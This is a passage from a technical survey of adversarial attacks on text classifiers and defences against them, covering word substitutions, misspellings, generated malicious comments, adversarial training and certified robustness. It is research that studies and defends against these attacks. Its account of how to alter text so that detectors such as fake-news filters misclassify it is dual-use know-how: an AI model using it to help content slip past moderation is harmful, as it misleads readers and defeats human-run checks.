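| FGA (a faster version of Genetic) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

The first four do not differ significantly from the original texts. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-ATTACK all get their replacements from a masked language model, whose suggestions can fit the sentence but change its meaning. BERT-ATTACK also scored best on most of the BODEGA tasks, so some of its apparent successes there may have come from texts whose correct label had changed.

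Readers in one study weren't sure that TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, while readers in the other labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals. These results are compatible because a reader can usually tell that a clumsy review is positive without being sure that every detail has survived. For sentiment, then, the thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose probably reject many attacks that kept the correct label. The thresholds make more sense for fact-checking, where changing one detail can make a true claim false.

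### Whether an evader needs to avoid suspicion

Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. Morris and colleagues had found similar rates of 57% and 19% for TextFooler on MR.

When readers suspected that a text had been altered, they identified 45.28% of the changed words. Including the changed words they missed in texts they took to be genuine would bring this figure closer to 30%. In a separate task, participants were told how many words had changed and asked to pick that many. They got 52.38% right, compared with a fifth or less for random choices.

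Ordinary readers would probably notice less. The questionnaire told participants that a program might have replaced words, so they were looking for signs of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts spread evenly over a range of up to 40% of words changed, and participants were more suspicious of texts with a larger share changed. In its original tests on reviews, TextFooler changed between 6% and 17% of words on average.

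Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 26% of those they rated "very clear". Dyrmishi and colleagues say that grammatical errors did not raise suspicion, but their table may show the opposite. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, and readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts in the "no" column and 44.6% in the "yes" column. If the columns record the answers to that question, readers were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors.

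One objection to these findings is that someone evading a filter may not care whether readers become suspicious. Morris and colleagues mention illegally copied PDFs, whose readers know the uploader has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues respond that fake news has to convince people as well as get past a detector. They cite an attack that produced the names "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo", which might fool a program but would make the story useless as propaganda.

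Both points are reasonable, depending on the situation. Altered text needs to look natural when a moderator reads it or when readers have to trust it, but this matters much less when readers already want the content. In either case, an attack fails if it destroys the original message or makes the text unreadable. Many of the altered texts were unreadable. They averaged 2.60 for clarity on a four-point scale, between "barely clear" and "almost clear", while the originals averaged 3.44.

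All of this evidence comes from reviews. Odd words might stand out more in a news article, which readers expect an editor to have checked. Articles rewritten by a language model should read more smoothly, but the human check in *MANTIS* covered only whether the claims were preserved, not whether readers noticed anything unusual.

### People attacking a classifier by hand

People might choose better synonyms than algorithms do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowd workers attacked a RoBERTa sentiment classifier using 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each round of changes, they saw the classifier's new prediction and confidence. The screen also highlighted the words that most affected the prediction.

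The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could replace words however they liked, but on 48.8% when they also had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The researchers ran four algorithms on the same reviews, then had other people rate the sentiment of every altered version.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries per valid success | Texts with added grammar errors |
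|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 11 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |

The workers were worse than the algorithms at keeping the sentiment, which was the main requirement. Multiplying the first two columns gives valid attacks on roughly 28% of reviews for the workers and 92% for TextFooler. Among the successful attacks that kept the sentiment, the workers' versions read no more naturally than any algorithm's.

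One review described a film with famous actors as "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which turns the complaint into praise. The raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly hostile. The surrounding text may also explain why BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of cases here but did so badly in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used much shorter texts. Averaging several people's ratings, as Mozes and colleagues did, also removes some individual mistakes.

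The workers' clearest advantage was that they needed only 11 queries per valid success, well within the limit of 50 at which BERT-ATTACK failed on news articles. However, this count excludes the queries needed to highlight the influential words. At one query per word, highlighting would add roughly 200 queries for an average IMDB review and bring the workers' total close to BAE's. The workers also spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews.

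It isn't clear how much the highlighting helped. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), a follow-up using the same data, found almost no link between a word's influence and how early workers replaced it, although attacks succeeded more often when the replaced words were more influential. Workers also chose more common replacements than the algorithms did. Their replacements were typically a little over half as common as the original words, while TextFooler's were about a twelfth as common.

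### Edits that should change the label

The attacks described so far search for edits that change a classifier's prediction but not the correct label. A classifier can also wrongly keep its prediction when an edit does change the correct label. Testing for only one of these errors can be misleading. A program that labels every review positive would never change its prediction, so these attacks would all fail, but it would miss every edit that turned praise into criticism.

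*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test for the second error. Researchers who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples so that the correct label changes. They do this without consulting a classifier, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses.

In one negative film review, the director's effort adds up to "so very little", the jokes are "copious", and the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the effort comes "to fruition", the jokes are "hilarious", and the film creates "a deep connection". Both versions praise the director's ambition and the "offbeat humour". A classifier that relied on that praise would give both versions the same label and get one wrong.

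A classifier that labels only one version in a pair correctly has 50% accuracy on that pair. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier labels every version correctly. For pairs with opposite labels, random guessing would give a consistency of 25%, and always giving both versions the same label would give 0%.

Fine-tuned BERT correctly classified 93.8% of the original IMDB reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it classified both versions correctly, was 77.8% over 488 pairs. These figures imply that BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong, so in nearly all of the remaining 22% of pairs it must have given both versions the same label, which is the error the test is designed to detect.

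Members of the research team who had not written the edits scored about as well on the edited reviews (93.9%) as on a sample of the originals (94.3%).

BERT did better on its task than the models tested on most of the other nine, where consistency fell as low as 8%. Still, a good score on a contrast set doesn't prove that a classifier has learned the task, because the editors can try only a few of the possible changes to each text. Schuster and colleagues altered news articles in a similar way, by adding and removing "not".

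### Training on both versions

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used such pairs for training as well as testing. Crowd workers rewrote IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed the rating. Others made subtler edits, adding that a fictional world was "supposed to be" fantastic, or putting "deep" in quotation marks to make it sarcastic.

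The pairs are meant to keep a classifier from relying on words that merely happen to correlate with the verdict. Suppose 100 training reviews mention the word "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. A classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of a negative review. Editors reversing the verdict have no reason to remove the word, so their rewritten versions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews that mention it. The combined data have 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts the verdict.

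The table shows accuracy on original and rewritten test reviews.

| Training data | Word counts: original | Word counts: rewritten | BERT: original | BERT: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
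| 19,000 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

A word-count classifier trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the rewritten ones. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because its pretraining covered text in which the shortcuts did not hold. Adding rewritten reviews to the training data helped both models on rewritten reviews, but some of this gain may come from learning the editors' style, since BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy.

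Text from other sources provides a better test. Training BERT on the pairs instead of 3,400 originals raised its score from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The pairs helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test set. The exception was a network using ELMo, an older kind of pretrained word vector, whose score fell 0.7 points on Amazon reviews.

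With the same amount of training data, BERT was 1.7 points less accurate on original IMDB reviews when trained on the pairs. This may be because rewriting cancels some useful clues. For example, "The plot is thin" is mild criticism, but an editor can leave it in a review rewritten to be positive, and a classifier trained on both versions would learn to ignore it.

Comparing equal amounts of data also favours the pairs, because reviewers' star ratings provide labels for free, whereas each rewrite cost 65 cents and took about five minutes. A developer would therefore choose between a few thousand rewrites and far more ordinary reviews. Adding 1,700 rewrites to a training set that already had 19,000 originals did not change BERT's accuracy on original reviews.

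The pairs also cover only a few of the ways to reverse a review's sentiment. When two workers rewrote the same review, their edits overlapped by only about a quarter, and the researchers kept one version of each review. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits are too simple. They had a language model make larger changes, still based on the original review. In some settings, training on the resulting reviews improved sentiment classification more than training on the hand-written pairs did.

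### DynaSent

Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) built *DynaSent*, a dataset of 121,634 sentences, in two rounds. They had people look for a classifier's mistakes without tying each new sentence to the label of an old one. Five crowd workers judged each finished sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

In the first round, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on about 3.8 million labelled texts and used it to search Yelp reviews for difficult sentences. For half of the sampled sentences, the classifier's prediction clashed with the review's star rating, such as a positive prediction for a sentence in a one-star review. Many of those predictions were right because bad reviews can contain praise, so the workers' judgments decided the label. For 47% of all sentences in the round, most workers chose the same label (positive, negative or neutral) and the classifier had predicted a different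 one.

For the second round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the first round's sentences. Workers chose a label and tried to write a sentence that fit it but that the classifier would mislabel. They succeeded about 19% of the time. One successful sentence was "This concept is really cool in name only."

Workers who wrote sentences from scratch tended to reuse a trick once they had found it, such as reporting someone else's praise and then denying it. The researchers therefore gave most workers a real Yelp sentence to edit, which produced longer and more varied sentences. The second round's test set contains only edited sentences.

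| Classifier or reader | Round 1 macro-F1 | Round 2 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Second classifier | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| People (conservative estimate) | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Both scores are 33.3 because the researchers selected each set of test sentences so that the classifier it was built to challenge would do no better than guessing. The first classifier did much better than the second on the second round, although it had less suitable training data. A test built around one model's mistakes therefore exaggerates how hard the sentences are for other models, which is why Gardner and colleagues did not use classifiers in their editing.

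The second classifier also did worse on ordinary reviews, dropping from 79.7 to 73.1 on Yelp. Potts and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mismatch between three-star reviews and DynaSent's neutral sentences, which express no opinion. When they had workers relabel part of SST, only 44 of 229 sentences marked neutral kept that label, and more than half became positive or negative.

In Yuan and colleagues' later tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo did far better on DynaSent than the fine-tuned models, but its best score of 77.2% was well below estimated human scores. That result dates from 2023, and stronger models may have closed much of the gap since then.

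## Defence experiments against word and character changes

Researchers defend classifiers against small edits either by training them on altered texts or by undoing the alterations before classification. Both approaches raise accuracy under attack in published experiments, but the gain depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt the attack to the defence.

### Training against the worst change

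Adversarial training looks for the allowed change to each training text that hurts the classifier most, then adjusts the classifier to reduce that harm. Let θ be the classifier's parameters, L its loss on a text x with label y, and δ a change from some allowed set. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

MANTIS, the defence against rewritten articles, can calculate the inner maximum exactly because it compares only six rewrites. Word substitution allows far more versions. If each word in a 20-word film extract has four possible replacements, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. The worst version can also change each time training updates the parameters, so the search would have to be repeated every time.

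One approximation is to run an attack in advance, store the altered texts and add them to the training data. The other works on the word vectors inside the classifier. Vectors can move by tiny amounts, so a gradient can show which shift does most harm. *Searching for an Effective Defender*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), gives the procedure, which for one training example goes like this:

1. Convert the words into vectors and calculate the loss.
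2. Calculate the gradient g, the direction in which shifting the vectors raises the loss fastest.
3. Move the shift δ a fixed distance α in that direction, so that δ becomes δ + α·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then update the parameters to lower the loss on the shifted vectors.

Suppose the input had only two numbers, with g = (3, 4) and α = 0.1. The length of g is 5, so the first shift is (0.06, 0.08). A second shift in the same direction brings the total to (0.12, 0.16), which has a length of 0.2. If the limit is 0.15, step 4 shrinks the total to (0.09, 0.12).

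Shifting word vectors during training takes a few extra gradient calculations, which is much less computation than an attack with hundreds of queries. But the shifted vectors rarely match real words, so the classifier trains mostly on inputs that no attacker could type. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) similarly divides methods for handling spelling errors into those that build the perturbation into one model's loss and those that train a general-purpose model on altered samples.

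### Old examples and fresh attacks

A classifier trained on stored attack examples may resist those examples but still misclassify new ones. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) show this difference in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. They used the word-substitution attack PWWS to alter a tenth of the training texts, then retrained several classifiers with the altered texts added. The table shows accuracy on AG's News, which involves sorting news articles into four topics.

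| Classifier | No defence, attacked | Retrained, tested on the old examples | Retrained, attack rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 37.5% | 86.5% | 52.0% |
| LSTM | 30.0% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| BERT | 68.0% | 94.5% | 78.0% |

The retrained LSTM's accuracy was 30 points lower when the attack searched for new examples than when it was tested on the old ones. Testing only on the old examples would have made retraining look like an almost complete solution. On IMDB reviews the defence helped the LSTM even less, raising its score under attack from 2.2% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that there were too few stored examples, because attacks on text are slow to run.

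### Giving synonyms one code

Their own defence, the synonym encoding method, removes the attacker's choices instead. It sorts the dictionary from the most common word to the least common and assigns codes as follows:

1. Take the next word without a code and find up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a set of word vectors.
2. If any neighbour already has a code, use the nearest one's code. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
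3. Give that code to every neighbour that still lacks one.

The classifier trains on the codes and receives only codes when in use. If "marvellous" and "wondrous" both have the code "wonderful", an attacker who replaces "wonderful" with "wondrous" does not change the classifier's input.

With this defence, BERT scored 89.3% on IMDB reviews under a fresh PWWS attack, compared with 52.2% after retraining on stored examples and 40.7% with no defence. The LSTM scored 77.3%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, probably because merging words also removes some useful distinctions between them.

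However, Wang and colleagues took the attacker's synonyms and the encoder's synonyms from the same word vectors, so the encoder had been built to cancel most of the replacements available to the attack. The near-perfect result for BERT is therefore little evidence of how the encoder would handle other replacements, such as those made by BERT-ATTACK, which doesn't choose its words from those vectors.

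To check whether merging words does much harm, the researchers replaced 10% of the words in news articles with random ones. A convolutional network lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. This suggests that merging does little harm when sorting news by topic, where many words indicate the same topic, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective.

### Correcting misspellings first

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of the classifier to correct spelling. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between. A bidirectional LSTM then predicts the intended words from the sentence's sequence of representations. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have identical representations, so swapping inner letters has no effect on the recogniser.

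The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. The researchers tried three ways of handling words outside it: leaving them unchanged, passing them to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing each one with the neutral word "a".

They tested these on sentences from SST, with an attack that could swap, drop, add or mistype letters inside words of at least four letters. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

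| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training with random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
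| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

This is stronger evidence than most defence experiments offer, because the attack searched against the recogniser and classifier together. For one edit, it tried every allowed change until one worked, so no other search could have found more successful attacks. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and then looked for a second, so it may have missed some successful pairs. Human readers found the sentiment intact in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, so the original label usually still applied.

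The best defence was not the most accurate recogniser. With the second recogniser as backup, the system got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% when it used "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by sensitivity, the number of different outputs that an attacker can produce:

sensitivity = average over sentences of (distinct outputs / misspelt versions tried).

If 20 misspellings of a word produce 5 different inputs for the classifier, sensitivity is 5/20, or 25%. For BERT, sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word and 14.7% with the second recogniser. Replacing every unknown word with "a" loses information, but it leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from.

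The recogniser had trained on the same four kinds of misspelling that the attack used. It also relies on first and last letters, which the attack never changed. An attacker who knew the design would probably start by changing those letters. The neutral word may also work poorly on news articles, which contain many names. On a separate task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because the recogniser changed names that were already correct.

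### The 2021 comparison

By 2021 there were many defences against word substitution but no good way to rank them. Papers used different synonym sources, query limits and caps on changed words, and most tested only a few attacks. Several defences also had access to the synonyms the attacker would use.

Li and colleagues therefore tested eleven existing and new defences on BERT under the same four limits:

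- The altered text's vector must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original's.
- The attack may consider at most 50 replacements for each word.
- It may change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or 30% in the much shorter AG's News articles.
- It may send at most 50 queries for each word in the text.

For an average IMDB review of 208 words, this allows about 20 changed words and 10,400 queries, still far more queries than a live service is likely to accept. The table shows accuracy on IMDB for the main kinds of defence. The TextBugger attack mixes misspellings with word substitutions.

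| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Stored attack examples | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| PGD (vector shifts) | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB (vector shifts) | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| ASCC (shifts towards synonyms) | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| RanMASK (random masking) | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
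| SAFER (random synonyms) | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant of FreeLB, drops the limit ε and takes more steps (ten on IMDB) so that training covers a wider region around each word. It was also slightly more accurate than plain BERT on unaltered reviews.

Its lead on IMDB, which Li and colleagues describe as large against every attack, was large over most of the other defences, but SAFER came close. With 1,000 attacked reviews, the 1.4-point gap to SAFER under BERT-ATTACK could easily be chance. Even with the best defence, BERT misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews.

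SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the answers, a design that also supports mathematical guarantees. On AG's News, SAFER scored 31.8% under TextFooler when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it took a vote among their predicted labels. If every copy receives the same label, the vote gives a confidence of 100% before and after a harmful replacement, so the attack has no sign of progress to follow. Li and colleagues judged that voting mainly hinders attacks that rely on confidence scores, so they used averaging in the main comparison.

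Defences also scored higher when they had the attacker's synonym list. With that list, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, and ASCC's rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. Even the lists meant to be separate overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list had 73% of the same synonyms. A defence facing completely unfamiliar replacements might therefore do worse than the table shows.

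### The 2025 comparison

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended the comparison to newer defences and more tasks. Two of its six datasets cover sentiment (MR and SST-2, the two-label version of SST). The other four test paraphrase recognition, logical inference and common sense, and none involves fake news. Wang and Lin left out defences that need a list of synonyms, and attacked the rest with TextFooler and TextBugger.

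Most of the newer methods are meant to reduce the classifier's overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the classifier towards targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling far below a set level. TTSO divides the classifier's raw scores by a temperature of 10 during training, before converting them into probabilities.

The table shows accuracy for two of the combinations of model and sentiment dataset. It also shows training time for RoBERTa on SST-2, relative to ordinary training.

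| Defence | Training time | BERT on SST-2: no attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeBERTa on MR: no attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 90.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 6.3 | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 89.2% | 5.4% | 30.1% |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 91.2% | 8.6% | 34.8% |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 91.4% | 6.7% | 35.5% |
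| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 90.6% | 17.5% | 45.3% |
| TTSO | 1.1 | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 90.3% | 47.8% | 56.8% |
| TTSO++ | 1.1 | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 90.2% | 49.4% | 57.2% |

None of the defences changed accuracy on unaltered text by more than about two points. PGD and FreeLB, which had helped in 2021, did almost nothing against TextFooler. This may be because Wang and Lin's FreeLB took fewer steps than FreeLB++, or because the attacks ran with default settings instead of the stricter 2021 limits. FreeLB++'s lack of a limit ε doesn't explain the difference. Wang and Lin set ε to 1, but their five steps of 0.03 were too short to reach it, so their FreeLB was effectively unlimited too.

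Those default settings also weaken the test, since Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler's usual thresholds allow many edits that change a text's meaning. Much of the difference between the defences in the table may come from how they respond to texts whose meaning has changed.

TTSO's large gains, which take almost no extra computation, need closer scrutiny. Wang and Lin cite earlier work by Raina and colleagues on an "illusion of robustness", in which extreme confidence hides a model's weaknesses from an attack. Training at a high temperature could produce this illusion if the division by 10 stops once training ends. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 at temperature 10, and deleting a key word lowers that to 0.90. Without the division, the two probabilities are 0.9999999999998 and 0.9999999997. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1, so TextFooler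 can't detect that the word matters.

Wang and Lin instead credit TTSO with correcting overconfidence, and part of the gain may be real. Testing TTSO against an attack that first rescales the scores, or one that uses only labels, would help determine how much.

TTSO++, the paper's own version of TTSO, adds half the entropy of the prediction to the temperature, so the temperature rises with the model's uncertainty. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only ranges from 10 to about 10.35. That seems too small a change to explain even the modest lead over TTSO.

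### Malicious comments on news posts

Some fake news detectors also use readers' comments, which gives an attacker a way in without touching the article. The correct label then stays the same by construction, which word substitution can't guarantee. Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, had a language model write three types of misleading comment. For a true report that a health bureau had found no new respiratory cases, a later version of the paper gives these examples:

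- A comment that distorts facts claims that the hospital really reported 47 new cases.
- One that relies on faulty reasoning asks why people must still wear masks if there are no cases.
- An emotional one says that a friend in the hospital knows of hidden deaths.

Their defence trains a BERT-based detector on all three types and adjusts the mix during training. In the later version, each type's share is proportional to one plus its vulnerability score, so scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 give shares of 28%, 32% and 40%. The original version used a different score, which rose with accuracy when the loss stayed the same, although higher accuracy should mean less vulnerability.

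The table shows macro-F1 in the original version. Weibo16 and Weibo20 are Chinese datasets and RumourEval-19 is English.

| Dataset | Test items | Original comments | Malicious comments, before training | Malicious comments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 182 | 0.895 | 0.788 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | 296 | 0.838 | 0.721 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 55 | 0.730 | 0.552 | 0.924 |

When each type of attack was tested separately, the average success rate before training was 21% for distorted facts, 24% for faulty reasoning and 28% for emotional comments. After training, the overall average was 12%.

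The trained detector scored higher on malicious comments than the untrained one had on genuine ones. A defence should at best restore the original score, so the detector has probably learned something from the malicious comments themselves. In the later version, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned to recognise patterns typical of the language model that wrote both the training and test comments. When they used three language models instead of one, the score on RumourEval-19 fell from 0.924 to 0.812, slightly below the 0.822 they now report for the original comments.

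Mixing the writers still leaves another possible shortcut. The instructions ask for comments that push readers towards the wrong verdict, such as by making real news look fake. If the comments tend to express doubt about true stories and support for false ones, a detector can do well by predicting the opposite of what they suggest. It would then do badly on sincere comments.

The evidence on unfamiliar types of comment is discouraging but hard to interpret. Leaving one type out of the method lowered macro-F1 on Weibo16 from 0.945 to between 0.728 and 0.751, below the 0.788 of the detector with no adversarial training. These scores appear to cover a mixture of comments, so they don't measure performance on the missing type alone. Training on all three types in fixed proportions, instead of adjusting the mix, lowered the score further, to 0.568. This is oddly far below the score with no adversarial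 training, which casts some doubt on the whole comparison.

Tong and colleagues tested the trained detector on the same malicious comments as the untrained one. Reusing the comments matters less here than it did for PWWS, because the language model generated them without querying any detector. An attacker could still generate many comments and post those that worked best against the trained detector.

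### Other attacks, natural shift and language models

A defence is more useful if it also helps against attacks it wasn't designed for. Wang and colleagues found that training BERT on PWWS examples raised its accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack from 40.7% to 57.4%, but both attacks drew on the same synonyms. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training on misspellings didn't carry over even to the same kinds of edit in words that the classifier hadn't seen altered.

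Defences that help against attacks also seem to help little under natural shift. FreeLB roughly tripled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, but it made little difference when Yuan and colleagues took classifiers trained on Amazon reviews and tested them on other kinds of text, such as tweets. Tweets differ from product reviews in much more than synonyms and typing errors.

There is much less evidence on classifiers built from large language models. Wang and Lin excluded them because Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3 were less accurate than fine-tuned encoders on unaltered text. The closest recent result is on rewritten articles, where MANTIS protected a fine-tuned Llama less well against publishers' styles than against the kinds of rewrite it had trained on.

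Prompted models are also vulnerable to malicious comments. In later tests by Tong and colleagues, the score of zero-shot Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters fell from 0.805 to 0.495 on Weibo16 when the model always chose its most likely answer. When its answers were slightly random, its score fell from 0.831 to 0.282, then recovered to 0.716 "after robust training". That recovery is hard to explain, since the researchers say the model was not trained on the task.

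## Mathematical results: bounds under shift and certified robustness

A classifier that scores well on new data or under attack may still fail on other data or under a better attack. Two kinds of mathematical result give guarantees beyond the cases tested. One limits how large a classifier's error can be in a new domain, and the other proves that no change from a stated set can alter the label the classifier gives a particular text.

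### A limit on error in a new domain

The best-known limit of the first kind is a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Take a family of classifiers, such as all those that one network could become through training, and let h be a member of it. Let ε_S(h) be its error rate in the source domain, which supplied the training data, and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target domain, where it will be used. Then

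ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Suppose a developer trains h on book reviews and wants to use it on reviews of kitchen appliances.

- **Source error, ε_S(h).** This is the share of book reviews that h gets wrong. The developer can estimate it from labelled book reviews kept out of training.
- **Distance between domains, D.** Pick any two classifiers in the family and count how often they disagree with each other. If they disagree on 5% of book reviews and 20% of kitchen reviews, the gap is 0.15. D is the largest gap that any pair produces. Estimating it takes texts from both domains but no labels.
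- **Error of the best joint classifier, λ.** For each classifier in the family, add its error on book reviews to its error on kitchen reviews. λ is the smallest total. If the best classifier gets 3% of book reviews and 4% of kitchen reviews wrong, λ is 0.07.

With a source error of 0.10, h gets at most 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 32% of kitchen reviews wrong.

When there are two labels, the proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On a kitchen review, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on kitchen reviews than on book reviews, and they can disagree on a book review only if one of them is wrong. The error of h on kitchen reviews is therefore at most its error on book reviews plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the two kinds of review.

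### Why the last term removes the guarantee

The developer can't measure λ without labelled kitchen reviews. In the extreme case, both domains contain exactly the same texts, but every label is reversed in the target domain. A classifier with no errors in the source domain then gets everything wrong in the target domain, although D is 0. The inequality still holds because any classifier is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, which makes λ equal to 1.

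Unlabelled texts can look identical whether or not their labels have changed. If the labels stayed the same, λ could be 0, but no calculation on the unlabelled texts can confirm this, so any guarantee has to assume that λ is small. Fake news can break this assumption. For example, when a new owner turns a reliable outlet into a propaganda site but keeps its style, the labels change while D may barely change.

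Even when λ is small, the limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose one classifier labels every review positive, and another labels book reviews positive and kitchen reviews negative. They always agree on book reviews and never agree on kitchen reviews, so a family that contains both has a D of 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. A large network can easily distinguish such domains, so its family probably contains a pair close to this one. SST's single sentences and IMDB's long reviews are just as easy to distinguish, yet BERT's average transfer loss between them was only about 4 points.

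### Proofs about individual texts

A certificate applies to one text, so it requires no assumptions about a whole domain. For a text x, let B(x) be the set of all versions that an attacker may produce, usually by replacing words with listed substitutes. A classifier f is certifiably robust on x if there is a proof that f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x), where y is the correct label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts with such a proof.

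Testing every version of a text is rarely possible. Even a 20-word extract with four substitutes per word has 95 trillion versions, which would take about a day to test at a billion per second. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review, which would take about 300 trillion years at the same speed.

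### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation, a technique from computer vision, to calculate limits on what the network can output for any allowed version of the text. For each word, they find the lowest and highest values in each position across the vectors for the word and all its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed vector. They then use the ranges for each layer's inputs to calculate ranges for its outputs, continuing through the network until they have a range for the final score.

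A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results gives its lowest output when each input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and each input with a negative weight is at its highest. The opposite choices give the highest output. If the next step never decreases as its input rises, applying it to both ends of this range gives its own lowest and highest outputs.

In a made-up sentiment model, each word vector has two numbers. A word's score is the first number minus the second, and the model labels a text positive if its words' scores add up to more than 0. The text is "great film", and an attacker may replace "great" with "good" and "film" with "movie".

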